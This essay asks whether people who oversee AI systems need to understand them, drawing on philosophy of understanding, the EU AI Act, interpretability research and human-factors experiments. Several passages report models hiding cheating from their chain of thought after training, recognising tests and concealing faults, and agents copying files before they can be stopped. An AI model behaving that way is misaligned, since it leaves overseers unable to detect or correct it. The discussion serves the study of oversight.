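Other people may not ask about those grounds. Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, in *Folk Attributions of Understanding*, tested whether the public shares the philosophers' judgments about luck. They found that people gave only a little weight to how someone had acquired a true belief, whether the question was about knowledge or understanding, and found no sign that people were readier to credit a lucky person with understanding than with knowledge, as Kvanvig's view would suggest. But they also give a reason to care about luck. If we credit people with understanding partly to mark them as worth deferring to, it may not be enough that they happen to be right this time. A company board that chooses an overseer because her account of the last model proved correct should also ask where she got it.

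### What a group can understand when no member does

In 1985, the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors. No single author could have done all the work or checked all the evidence. Hardwig concluded that we must either accept that a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or say that only the group knows it. Knowledge of large AI models is similarly divided among people. The person who prepared the training data may know little about the model's circuits, and the interpretability researcher may never have seen the product in use.

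People can divide knowledge among themselves in this way fairly easily, since each author can rely on the others' results. It is less clear that they can divide a grasp of connections. In later work, Kenneth Boyd finds problems both with the view that a group understands something only if most of its members do and with the view that its understanding can go beyond theirs. Sven Delarivière defends collective understanding by looking at what a group can do. This fits the account of practical understanding he developed with Bart Van Kerkhove. As Stuart describes that account, to understand something is to have enough of the abilities that the context calls for. Chen and colleagues also allow for collective understanding. They define a *distributed system* as a unit made up of trained models, people or other resources, which may understand something that none of its members does. Their examples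 include the scientific community, and a language model together with the person who prompts it to reason step by step.

The sepsis alarm shows how this could work. Suppose an engineer knows the points and the threshold but has never visited the ward, and the head nurse knows when nurses order the lactate test but has never seen the program. A manager who knows neither is considering testing everyone. When he asks, the head nurse tells him that 1,000 patients would then have a test order, and the engineer tells him that the alarm always sounds for a patient with one. So he expects 1,000 alarms. If he considers raising the threshold to 4, he can ask the engineer what the alarm would do then and again get the right answer.

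None of the three has realized that the alarm has been measuring the nurses' worry, but together they can answer many of the questions that Ruth can. If we judge understanding by what someone can do, the group seems to have some understanding of the alarm.

It also depends on a manager who happened to ask the right people the right things. For a group to answer what-if questions reliably, several things must be true of its members:

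- Between them, they know every dependence that the question involves. The ones most easily missed lie between two people's jobs, such as the effect of the nurses' habits on the program's input.
- Somebody notices that there is a question to ask, and knows who has each part of the answer.
- They mean the same thing by the same words. If the engineer says "test" and means the order, while the nurse hears it as the result, they will agree on a false prediction.
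- Each has good reason to trust what the others report.
- Somebody combines the parts and can act on the answer, or reach a person who can.

All this takes time. If a group takes 10 minutes to notice a problem, an hour to find the right engineer, 30 minutes to work out what would happen and 5 minutes to intervene, it needs 105 minutes. That is quick enough for a hospital policy that begins next week, but too slow to stop an AI agent that will finish copying a company's files in 20 minutes. The group can work out answers in advance, but only to questions it has thought of. For an unexpected question, it may need one person on duty who already knows enough of the map herself.

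An AI model could be one of the members that the group consults. Stuart denies that any current or near-future algorithm has practical understanding of its own, which he thinks requires skills that one is responsible for having. But he thinks AI can increase the skills of people and communities, as a tool or as a collaborator. If a team learns from its AI tool to spot the warning signs in a model's behaviour, rather than only forwarding the tool's answers, it keeps that skill when the tool fails.

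### Labels written by AI models

Researchers already need AI models as explainers because networks have too many parts for people to read about one by one. In 2023, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-4 to write a short description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of the model with the circuit for names. The procedure had three steps:

1. GPT-4 received pieces of text along with the neuron's activity on each token, and wrote a description of what the neuron responded to.
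2. Given only the description and some further text, GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activity on each token.
3. The researchers compared the predictions with the real activity. The score was roughly the correlation between the two, so 1 meant that they rose and fell together perfectly and 0 meant that they were unrelated.

Most of the descriptions scored poorly. A little over 1,000, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. Both models are now old, and newer explainers may do much better, but a description can score well and still be wrong. For example, an explainer might label a neuron "Paris" when it responds to capital cities in general.

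| | She | flew | to | Paris | from | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Predicted from the label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.76, even though the label is wrong about one of the two words that matter. In 2023, Jing Huang and colleagues examined GPT-4's descriptions of neurons and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates. They also intervened on the neurons and found little or no evidence that the neurons affected the model's behaviour in the ways the descriptions implied.

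Like a proxy model, a label can be right on average but wrong in the cases that matter most to an overseer. If a feature is active in 980 passages about weddings and 20 about forged documents, the label "weddings" fits 98 percent of them, but someone searching the labels for signs of forgery would miss the feature.

Automated interpretability agents can do better because they run experiments instead of describing examples. In 2024, researchers at MIT presented MAIA, an agent that studies the parts of image-recognition networks. It creates or edits pictures, observes how a neuron responds, revises its hypothesis, and tries again. A similar agent could replace "Paris" with "Rome" and discover that the label was too narrow. Such tests make its account better supported, just as altering some applications did for the auditor's map.

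People still have to check the agents' work, as METR's investigators learned when they used agents to read the Hugging Face transcripts. A small check can miss many mistakes. If a person examines a random 100 of an agent's 10,000 labels and finds no mistakes, she can be about 95 percent confident only that fewer than 300 of the 10,000 are wrong.

### The reasoning that a model writes out

Many language models write out a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. Overseers can read it without special equipment, so it is their most convenient explanation. But a model can produce plausible steps that don't describe how it reached its answer, as Claude did when it gave the school method for adding 36 and 59. When such an account happens to be correct, a user who believes it has Gettier luck, like the person who believed Stan.

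*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, measured how often models leave out something that influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent.

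With rates like these, an overseer can learn a lot from what a chain of thought contains but much less from what it leaves out. Suppose that a model cheats on 1 percent of its tasks, mentions this in a quarter of those cases, and never mentions cheating when it hasn't cheated. If the chain of thought mentions cheating, the overseer knows that the model cheated. If it doesn't, the chance that the model cheated falls only from 1 percent to about 0.75 percent.

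She is more likely to catch a repeated fault. If the model cheats on ten tasks, and each chain of thought has an independent 25 percent chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one will is 94 percent. Reading chains of thought can therefore be a good way to discover a habit, even when it is a poor way to confirm that a single important decision was sound. But if the model omits the same kind of thing every time, reading more examples won't help.

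Training can make this worse. In another 2025 study, OpenAI's researchers found that a monitor caught cheating on programming tasks far more often when it read the model's chain of thought than when it saw only the model's actions and answers. But when they penalized the model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. A developer who trains a model to produce reassuring explanations may therefore remove the evidence that made the explanations useful.

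Overseers also cannot assume that later models will be as easy to read as earlier ones. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. An overseer who only counts warnings could mistake such a change for a drop in cheating. If a model cheats on 100 of 10,000 tasks and mentions it in 25 of those cases, and its successor cheats just as often but mentions it in only 10, she will see warnings fall by more than half.

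## What oversight requires, and whether it requires understanding

An overseer who sees a model's warnings fall by half still has to find out whether this is good news and, if it isn't, do something about it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, begin with the purpose of her job, which they take to be mainly the reduction of risk. They propose that a person can do it effectively only if she meets four conditions:

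- *Causal power*: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects. Someone working beside a factory robot needs a stop button that works. Someone who oversees a tool for rating university applicants may only need the authority to disregard its ratings.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation to recognize a risk and to know which action would reduce it.
- *Self-control*: she can decide on an action and carry it out. A person who watches a fleet of self-driving cars may fail this condition if the work is so dull that her mind wanders.
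- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees the admissions tool could meet the other three conditions and use his position to overrule high ratings for applicants of colour.

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for what happens. If they are right, a hospital can't make someone responsible for an alarm's failures just by putting him on the rota. If he has no way to foresee a failure, he isn't responsible for it, and his presence doesn't make the patients any safer.

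### What counts as epistemic access

Sterz and colleagues define epistemic access as sufficient knowledge of one's decision situation. An overseer should know what the system is doing, what the risks and benefits are, how she can influence the system, what each intervention would lead to, and which result would be best. She may also need to know social norms, for instance to recognize that an output is insulting. She doesn't need perfect knowledge, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough for a given job.

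Much of this is knowledge of plain facts, but knowing what each intervention would lead to is knowledge of dependence. Epistemic access therefore already includes a small map, like the one Mary has of the subway. It can be a map of the system's surroundings. The person beside the robot needs to know that the stop button cuts the power and that the arm will then drop whatever it is holding, but not how the robot's software plans its movements.

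Understanding the system is also only one of many things that affect epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight and connect fourteen of them with epistemic access. These include how understandable the system is, the overseer's training and tiredness, time pressure, and knowledge of the field in which people use the system. For example, an overseer who has three seconds to react cannot use even an excellent explanation of the model.

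Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, build on these conditions and ask who should meet them. They distinguish three layers of oversight. In one of their examples, a hospital uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in brain scans:

- In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects the tool's report on one patient.
- In the systemic layer, a developer looks at results from many patients, notices that the tool is getting worse, and retrains it.
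- In the compliance layer, an officer who enforces regulations and contracts can order the retraining.

None of these people has to know everything the others know, provided they pass on what they find. Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on several kinds of work. In a hiring example, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave a problem to the other.

They also divide the knowledge needed for monitoring into three steps. The relevant information has to be available, the overseer has to notice it, and she has to interpret it correctly. Tom failed at the third step with the sepsis alarm. When the hospital tested everyone, he had the information that the hit rate had risen, and he noticed it, but he took it for an improvement. A better dashboard would not have corrected him unless it showed how the alarm depended on the nurses.

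### What European law asks an overseer to understand

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight compulsory for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, such as those used in hiring and credit assessment. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Providers, the companies that supply these systems, have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. They must also enable overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

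- "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, and monitor its operation
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely

Article 14 concerns understanding the system's capacities and limitations, which is narrower than understanding the system itself. Sterz and colleagues likewise read the requirement as not covering every detail of the system. Because the provider only has to "enable" this understanding, it could comply with Article 14 even if the overseer failed to understand. However, Sterz and colleagues note that Article 26 separately calls for overseers with the necessary competence and training.

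Suppose the Act applied to the sepsis alarm. Tom can recite that the alarm catches 80 percent of patients with sepsis and does not use the test's result. These are facts about its capacities and limitations, so on a narrow reading he understands what the law requires him to understand.

The rest of the list makes this reading hard to defend. The stated purpose of the requirement to understand includes "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". Tom would not detect the dysfunction, because it looks like success to him. He would also misinterpret the output, because once every patient has the test, the alarm goes off for every patient.

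The right facts could still be enough. The manufacturer could warn that the hit rate holds only while nurses choose whom to test. This limitation is also an arrow on Ruth's map. An overseer who received the warning and could apply it when the hospital changed its policy would have the understanding she needed without studying the program. So Article 14 seems to require some grasp of what a model's performance depends on, but not objectual understanding of the whole model.

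Inspectors will find this hard to check. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), defining when an overseer understands a system's limitations well enough is an unsolved problem. Sterz and colleagues point out that the requirement for a stop button is concrete, while the one about understanding is vague. The list also never mentions the system's inputs, they note, though the trouble in Tom's case began with one.

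Providers now have longer to prepare. According to the National Law Review, the rules for many high-risk systems would have applied from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set later dates, partly because the technical standards were late:

| Systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
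| High-risk AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

For most systems already on the market by the relevant date, the rules will apply only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. The amendment also weakened a more general duty, so companies must now support staff who work with AI in learning about it, but no longer have to ensure that they know enough.

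### Four tasks in oversight

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide what to do, intervene, and then monitor the effects. The role of understanding is clearer if we divide the work slightly differently, since an overseer may have to notice a failure, diagnose it, choose an intervention, or approve a system before anyone uses it.

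To notice a failure, an overseer needs something to compare the system's results with. A radiologist who examines a scan herself can see bleeding that the tool missed. She needs a good understanding of brains to do this, but doesn't need to understand neural networks. A manager who sees only monthly totals can notice a sudden rise in missed cases if he knows the usual number. Understanding the system matters more when a failure looks like success, as it did to Tom, or when nobody can check the output independently.

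Diagnosing a fault nearly always requires some understanding of what the results depend on. Suppose the tool starts missing more cases in March, after the hospital bought a new scanner and the manufacturer updated the software that same month. An investigator has to realize that either change could be the cause. She can then run February's scans through the updated software. If it misses cases that the old version caught, the update is at fault. Her map needs only three nodes, for the scanner, the software and the missed cases. She needs to look for circuits inside the network only if the hospital or manufacturer has to know what went wrong in the update.

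How much an overseer needs to understand to choose an intervention depends on the options. Switching the tool off requires the least understanding, but if the tool also moves urgent scans to the front of the queue, switching it off will delay treatment for patients whose bleeding it would have caught. A hospital could instead stop using it only for the groups of patients affected by the failure, but then somebody must find out which groups those are. An obvious remedy can also backfire, as raising the threshold of Ruth's alarm would have done.

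Approval is the hardest of the four because most of the cases that matter haven't happened yet. A passenger who pulls the emergency brake only has to see that something is wrong, but the engineer who certified the brake had to know beforehand whether it would work on wet rails. Understanding could make the most difference at approval, but Article 14 doesn't cover that stage because it concerns the period when a system is in use.

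### The argument that overseers need understanding

One can put the case for objectual understanding as an argument with four premises:

1. Overseers matter most in cases that nobody has tested, because developers can usually fix the failures that tests reveal.
2. To prevent harm in an untested case, an overseer has to know what the system is likely to do and what would happen if she intervened.
3. These are what-if questions, and no record contains the answers, because nobody has tried the case.
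4. Only someone who grasps how the parts of the system depend on one another can answer such questions reliably.

Therefore, overseers need objectual understanding of the systems they oversee.

The first premise has some support in Article 14, which aims oversight especially at risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements. But some of those risks are well known. A manufacturer may report that its tool misses 3 percent of bleeds, and a radiologist can catch many of these by reading the scans herself. The premise is true of rare and surprising failures, but these are only some of the failures an overseer has to catch.

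The emergency brake is a counterexample to the second premise. An overseer doesn't have to predict what a system will do if she can see that it is going wrong, stop it in time, and do so safely. Many dangerous failures don't meet all three conditions. For example, an AI agent that can copy a company's files in 20 minutes may finish before anyone notices.

The fourth premise also needs a qualification, because an overseer can sometimes learn what the model does in a new case by running it on that case in a safe setting, without understanding why it does it. But somebody has to think of the case first, and a person with a map of the system is more likely to. Ruth would ask about universal testing because she knows that the alarm depends on test orders, while Tom has no particular reason to ask.

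The conclusion is therefore too strong. It follows only that if a failure is new, hard to see or hard to stop, someone who can act in time needs to grasp the dependences that lead to it. She may not need to grasp any others. Some of the dependences that lead to the failure may lie outside the AI model; Ruth, for example, needed to know about the nurses at least as much as about the program.

### The case for relying on a good record

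Other philosophers doubt that people must understand a system to rely on it. Much of this debate began with computer simulations. In 2009, Paul Humphreys called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person if she doesn't know all the steps that matter to whether its result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque if her human limits prevent her from knowing them all.

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) give two reasons a person may be unable to follow a computation. She may have no access to the steps, or she may have access but be unable to check them all. Someone who has downloaded DeepSeek-V4-Pro has access to every step but could never check them all. Julian Newman had replied to Humphreys that well-designed software isn't opaque, because engineers build it from modules that people can check separately. That argument applies less well to a trained network, because nobody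 designed its internal organization.

If people had to check every step, nobody would be justified in believing the results of most simulations. Durán and Formanek think this asks too much. They propose *computational reliabilism*, which adapts Alvin Goldman's theory of knowledge. In its simplest form:

If a person's belief p comes from the results of a reliable simulation m, then the belief is justified.

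A simulation is reliable if it tends to give true results. Goldman compares this to an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's is more likely to be good than if an unreliable machine had made today's by luck. This holds even if the drinker doesn't know how the machine works.

She does need grounds for thinking it reliable. Durán and Formanek identify four sources:

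- *Verification and validation.* Engineers verify that a program correctly carries out the mathematical model behind it, and validate the results by comparing them with the world.
- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers see whether differently built models agree. One team compared two simulations of an epidemic, one of which represented individual Italians while the other modelled travel between populations.
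- A history of successful and unsuccessful use.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak on its own.

They add that these methods must also be reliable. Nobody should trust a simulation that uses random numbers if the program supplying them isn't random.

The ethicist Alex John London made a similar case about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it relieves pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. They rely on evidence that the drugs work. London thinks people should likewise judge medical AI by whether it proves accurate and reliable, partly because doctors' theories about why a treatment works have often turned out to be wrong.

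This view fits a good deal of ordinary oversight. A radiologist who knows from careful trials that a tool misses 3 percent of bleeds in patients like hers can reasonably decide how far to rely on it, and she would gain little by studying its attention heads.

The four sources may not all carry over to neural networks. Engineers can verify that a computer multiplies a network's weights correctly, but most tasks have no mathematical model of the right method to compare the network with. Agreement between models is weaker evidence if they learned from similar data. Two networks trained on photographs of wolves in snow might both mistake a husky in snow for a wolf.

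### What a record leaves out

A record may not apply outside the conditions in which it was collected. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) discusses a neural network trained to do part of the work of a climate model. The network was highly accurate on test cases like those in its training, but it failed when the sea surface warmed by more than 4 degrees Celsius beyond its training data, and a climate model needs to work in a warmer world. Buijsman and Durán acknowledge that computational reliabilism doesn't provide a way to determine the range of cases for which a model is reliable.

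A defender of records can answer that the record should cover more cases. One of Buijsman and Durán's other examples supports this. AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, works well for nearly all of them. One explanation is that scientists had already catalogued almost every basic shape that a single unit of a protein can take, so new proteins rarely fall far outside what the model learned. When people can cover the range of cases this well, a record may be all they need. But somebody has to know that the range is covered, which means knowing what the model's success depends on. It is hard to say what complete coverage would be for a chatbot that will answer any question from anyone.

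Durán has since argued, in *Beyond transparency* (2025), that reliability is more than a good score. The paper describes a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces, using more than 1,850 identity photographs. The network scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 means chance and 1 means perfect separation of the two groups. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggested that the original result did not come just from memorizing the photographs.

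Durán denies that this score justifies believing that anyone is a criminal. He doesn't think looking inside the network would justify that belief either, since it would show only which distances and curves the network used. A defender of looking inside could reply, as Durán recognizes, that discovering that a network labels people criminals by the shape of their mouths is a good reason to distrust it. Both sides can agree that an overseer needs to know where the labels came from. A conviction records what police and courts did, so a network trained on convictions could learn their prejudices and still score well.

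A record is even weaker evidence if a model can tell when it is being tested, as some AI models sometimes can, unlike a drug in a clinical trial. Suppose an approver thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a model has a fault affecting one task in 1,000. If she runs 3,000 tests and sees no failure, the chance falls to about 0.3 percent. Now suppose the model recognizes 90 percent of the tests and hides the fault in those. Only 300 tests count, and the chance falls to 3.8 percent. If the model recognizes every test, the chance stays at 5 percent, however many she runs.

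A little knowledge of the model's internals could restore some of the tests' value. If researchers find the pattern of activity that appears when a model recognizes a test, they can suppress that pattern and run the tests again without understanding the rest of the model. But if the model also recognizes tests in other ways, researchers may approve it because of the new results while it still hides its faults.

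Partial understanding can mislead people in simpler cases too. Doctors once gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which can lead to sudden death. A large trial then found that more patients died with the drugs than without them. The doctors were right about both connections but had missed another effect of the drugs.

The same thing could happen on Ruth's ward. Suppose a new manager believes the alarm responds to the lactate test's result, when it responds only to the order for the test. He would expect universal testing to find patients the nurses had overlooked, and he might argue for it more confidently than Tom, who has no theory of how the alarm works. A reliabilist could conclude that having no theory is better than having a wrong one. But Tom's record doesn't protect the hospital either, because he too assumes the alarm will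 keep working.

The hospital could settle the matter by testing everyone for one day. About 33 patients arrive on an average day. Ruth expects 33 alarms, Tom expects three or four, and the manager expects alarms only for patients with worrying results. By evening, Tom and the manager would know they were wrong. The hospital would have used Ruth's map to choose the test, and the result would give the others a reason to believe her. The hospital could then approve the alarm for wards where nurses choose whom to test, and require someone to examine it again before that practice changes.

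## How people with and without understanding perform as overseers

The hospital example of Ruth and Tom is invented, so it can't show whether people who understand how a system works oversee it better than people who only know facts about it. Few researchers have tested this directly. Some of the closest tests date from the 1980s and used machines without AI.

### A control panel with and without an explanation

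In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) taught 40 people to use a small control panel with a power switch, a selector, two buttons and four lights. Their task was to make one of the lights flash. Everyone learned the same ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for faults.

Half the people learned the procedures by rote. The other half first studied a diagram and a description of the panel as a weapons control on the starship *Enterprise*. Power flowed from the ship through an energy booster into two accumulators, and the selector determined which accumulator could fire the phasers. This group had to pass a quiz on the connections before learning the procedures.

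| | Studied how it worked | Learned by rote |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct responses over three tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct responses after a week | 78% | 71% |
| Shortcuts used after a week, where one existed | 48% | 16% |

The shortcuts are the best evidence that people understood how the parts depended on one another, because nobody had taught those shortcuts. Kieras and Bovair had deliberately put unnecessary steps in some of the procedures. For example, if the booster's light stayed off, no power could reach the phasers, but the procedure still included choosing an accumulator and pressing the firing button. Anyone who could follow the power through the diagram could see that these steps were pointless.

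People needed 19 minutes on average to learn how the panel worked, and this saved them less than 13 minutes on the procedures. The explanation may not be worth the time for somebody who will only use these ten procedures.

Studying the diagram also didn't prevent every mistake. In one fault, the main accumulator's light was on but the phasers wouldn't fire. The light meant that the accumulator was working, so the fault had to be in the phasers, and trying the other accumulator was useless. Most people in both groups tried it anyway. After a week, those who had studied the diagram handled this fault correctly only 11 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the others. Those who had studied the diagram were also more likely to declare the panel broken without pressing a firing button. An overseer who made that mistake would give up on a system she could still have controlled.

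In a second experiment, ten people had to work out the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. The five who had studied the diagram needed an average of 7.4 actions to make the light flash for the first time, close to their method's minimum of seven. Four of the other five started with an easier method that could be done in five actions, but they needed an average of 26. They tried combinations, sometimes working from left to right across the panel. Some suspected that the panel worked at random or that the experimenters were tricking them.

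By their third round of faults, the people without the diagram had learned enough by trial and error to need about as few actions as the others had needed in their second. But they could press the wrong button as often as they liked without hurting anyone, which isn't true of most systems that need an overseer.

### Connections and general principles

The people who studied the diagram had learned an entertaining story, what each component was for, and which control affected what. *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* (Kieras, 1984) separated these three kinds of information with 30 new participants, who again had to work out how to operate the panel.

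One group learned the connections and the *Enterprise* story. A second group learned the same connections without the story, and the parts had uninformative names such as "pulser" and "buffer". A third group read about the imaginary physics of phasers, including matter, antimatter and energy stored in collapsing rings, but learned nothing about the controls. This group also had a diagram and had to pass a quiz. The last group learned neither the connections nor the physics. The table gives the average number of actions people tried in each situation.

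| | With the *Enterprise* story | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned how the controls connected | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Did not | 17.7 | 24.3 |

This experiment comes closest of any here to comparing Paul with Mary. The people who had studied phaser physics knew many facts about the system and could answer questions about them, yet they needed nearly three times as many actions as those who knew only which parts were connected. The groups were small, with ten people in each group that learned the connections and five in each of the others. Real physics might also have been more useful than a made-up theory with no mention of a switch.

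Kieras and Bovair had already argued that an explanation helps only if people can use it to infer what to do. Such an explanation can be very shallow. Participants in these experiments didn't learn how an accumulator stored energy, and they didn't need to. Telephone users gain nothing from learning how the exchange works, because the procedure for making a call is short and easy to remember.

*The effects of type of knowledge upon human problem solving* (Morris and Rouse, 1985) reports a less encouraging result from PLANT, a computer simulation of a production process. People had to keep production going while they diagnosed failures, some of them unfamiliar. The unfamiliar failures were an important part of the test because Morris had argued in her thesis, *Human Problem Solving in Process Control* (1983), that operating such a process increasingly meant solving problems.

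All four groups received minimal instructions. One group also learned procedures, another learned principles describing the dynamic relationships in the process, and a third learned both. A written test at the end confirmed that the groups knew different things. But the extra instruction made no difference to how much they produced or how well they diagnosed unfamiliar failures. The only benefit was that the procedures helped people keep the process steadier.

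This counts against the idea that teaching people how parts depend on one another will make them better overseers. It is weaker evidence against the value of understanding those relationships, because a person can describe a relationship in a written test but be unable to use it when something breaks. The principles in PLANT may have been too far removed from the controls, or everyone may have learned the important relationships by running the process. Either explanation would fit Kieras's finding that the useful knowledge was about what each control did.

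Practice may teach some of this better than instruction. *On Looking into the Black Box* (Rouse and Morris, 1985) describes a 1982 experiment by Kessel and Wickens. Some people learned to control a system by hand, while others learned by monitoring it under automatic control. When both groups then monitored the automatic system, those who had controlled it by hand did better, even though they could no longer feel its movements through the control stick. Kessel and Wickens inferred that the two groups had different mental models of the system. But the experiment measured only their monitoring, and the manual group may simply have learned which signs to watch.

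### Three Mile Island

In March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania misjudged the state of a reactor even though its instrument readings were largely correct. President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate, and it reported that October.

Water under high pressure carried heat away from the reactor's core. Operators judged how much water the system held by the level in a connected tank, the pressurizer. This normally works, because adding water raises the level.

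Early on 28 March, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed a few seconds later, but it stuck open. Water escaped, the pressure fell, and some of the remaining water began to boil. The steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the water level there rose while the reactor was losing water.

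The operators could see that the pressure was falling and the level rising. They had been trained to avoid filling the pressurizer completely, and they concluded that the system had too much water. They cut the emergency supply from about 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. A light on the control panel had gone out because the electrical signal holding the relief valve open had stopped, and the operators took this to mean that the valve was shut. The valve was still open, and more than two hours passed before anyone closed a backup valve. By then the core had been short of water long enough to suffer severe damage.

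The only important link on the operators' map was from the amount of water to the level. They also needed to see that an open valve lowers the pressure, that low pressure makes the water boil, and that boiling raises the level. With those links in mind, they would have seen low pressure and a high level as a sign of a possible leak.

The Kemeny commission concluded that the Three Mile Island accident would have remained minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. It found their training too shallow, but it also criticized the plant's managers, the manufacturer, the regulator and the control room, where more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. We can't tell from a single accident how much a better understanding of the plant would have helped people working in those conditions.

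A good rule might have been enough at Three Mile Island. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut the cooling water. Engineers at the company that built both reactors saw the danger and recommended clearer instructions, but these never reached Three Mile Island. An operator could have followed such an instruction without knowing why the water level rose. But someone had to understand the boiling to write the instruction, and it would not have prepared the operator for an accident it did not cover.

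### Models that people can read

One of the best-known arguments for readable AI comes from a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. In the 1990s, researchers found that the model, trained on hospital records, had learned the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often in those records, because hospitals treated them so aggressively, often in intensive care. A hospital that used this rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that kept those patients alive.

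Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015 with a model that doctors could inspect. In simplified form, it computes

score = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

with a further term for each of a few pairs of factors. Each f is a curve or a pair of values that a doctor can look at separately. The asthma term lowered the score, and a doctor who knew about the intensive treatment could see why and remove it. Caruana and colleagues reported that the model was about as accurate as the best opaque models they tried.

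The doctors could see from the model that its score depended on asthma, but they needed their knowledge of hospitals to understand why the records contained that pattern and what would happen if treatment changed. The paper by Caruana and colleagues shows that a readable model can give a suitable expert the chance to notice such a problem. It doesn't establish how many doctors would have noticed without help, because it did not include an experiment on doctors.

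In experiments with 3,800 participants, published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people take such a chance. Participants saw details of New York apartments, guessed what price a model would estimate for each, saw the model's estimate, and then made their own. The model used either two features of the apartment or eight, and only some participants could see its formula.

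People who saw the two-feature formula were better at predicting the model's estimates, but people who saw any formula were worse at correcting the model when it made a large mistake about an unusual apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra information overloaded them.

Suppose a formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom. Anyone who sees it can predict that a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms will get a high estimate. To realize that the estimate is too high, they also need to know that a third bathroom adds little to an apartment for one or two people. The experiment tested how well people understood the way the model's output depended on its inputs, and those with a clear formula understood it better. But catching the mistake also took knowledge of apartments and enough attention to use it. The participants were members of the public, not estate agents,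 so professionals might have done better.

### Explanations from language models

No one can show a large language model's whole formula on a screen, so more recent experiments have used explanations that the models write. In 2025, Marvin Limpijankit and colleagues tested how well an explanation of one answer helps people predict what the model will do when the input changes. This is a test of dependence, because people have to work out which parts of the input the answer relied on. The explanations helped with summaries of news stories but were much less useful for medical suggestions.

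In a larger study, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Harry Mayne and colleagues compared 18 models on about 7,000 altered questions. The models' explanations closed 11 to 37 percent of the gap between a predictor's accuracy without them and perfect accuracy. A predictor that was right 70 percent of the time without an explanation might improve to about 76 percent with one. Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were badly misleading. The predictors were other AI models, so the result shows that the explanations contained useful information, but not that a busy person would find it.

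### Overseers with little time or little choice

Predicting a model correctly is only part of an overseer's job. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding aims: taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and combining human and machine judgments to get a better result than either would alone.

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) studied people taking over when a simulated delivery drone got into trouble. The 274 participants watched videos from the drone as it ran into ten problems, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI system left all six actions available, or only four, two or one.

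In the first nine emergencies, the AI always left the correct action available. People with only one option chose faster and made fewer mistakes than the rest, as one would expect. Reducing the options from six to two produced no measurable improvement. So the only group that benefited was the one whose members could only accept or reject the AI's choice. Across all the groups, people rejected all the available actions less than 2 percent of the time.

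In the last emergency, every available action led to a crash. The people with one option felt less responsible for the crash than the others. They also rated their own knowledge lower, although everyone had seen the same videos and sensor readings. Like the illusion of explanatory depth, this is a reason not to measure overseers' understanding by asking them how much they understand.

Faas and colleagues varied the participants' choices but not their understanding, so the experiment can't show whether understanding the drone better would have helped. But it suggests that we may learn little about an overseer from her good results. If the only available action is right 95 percent of the time and she always accepts it, she will be right 95 percent of the time even if she never looks at what the drone is doing.

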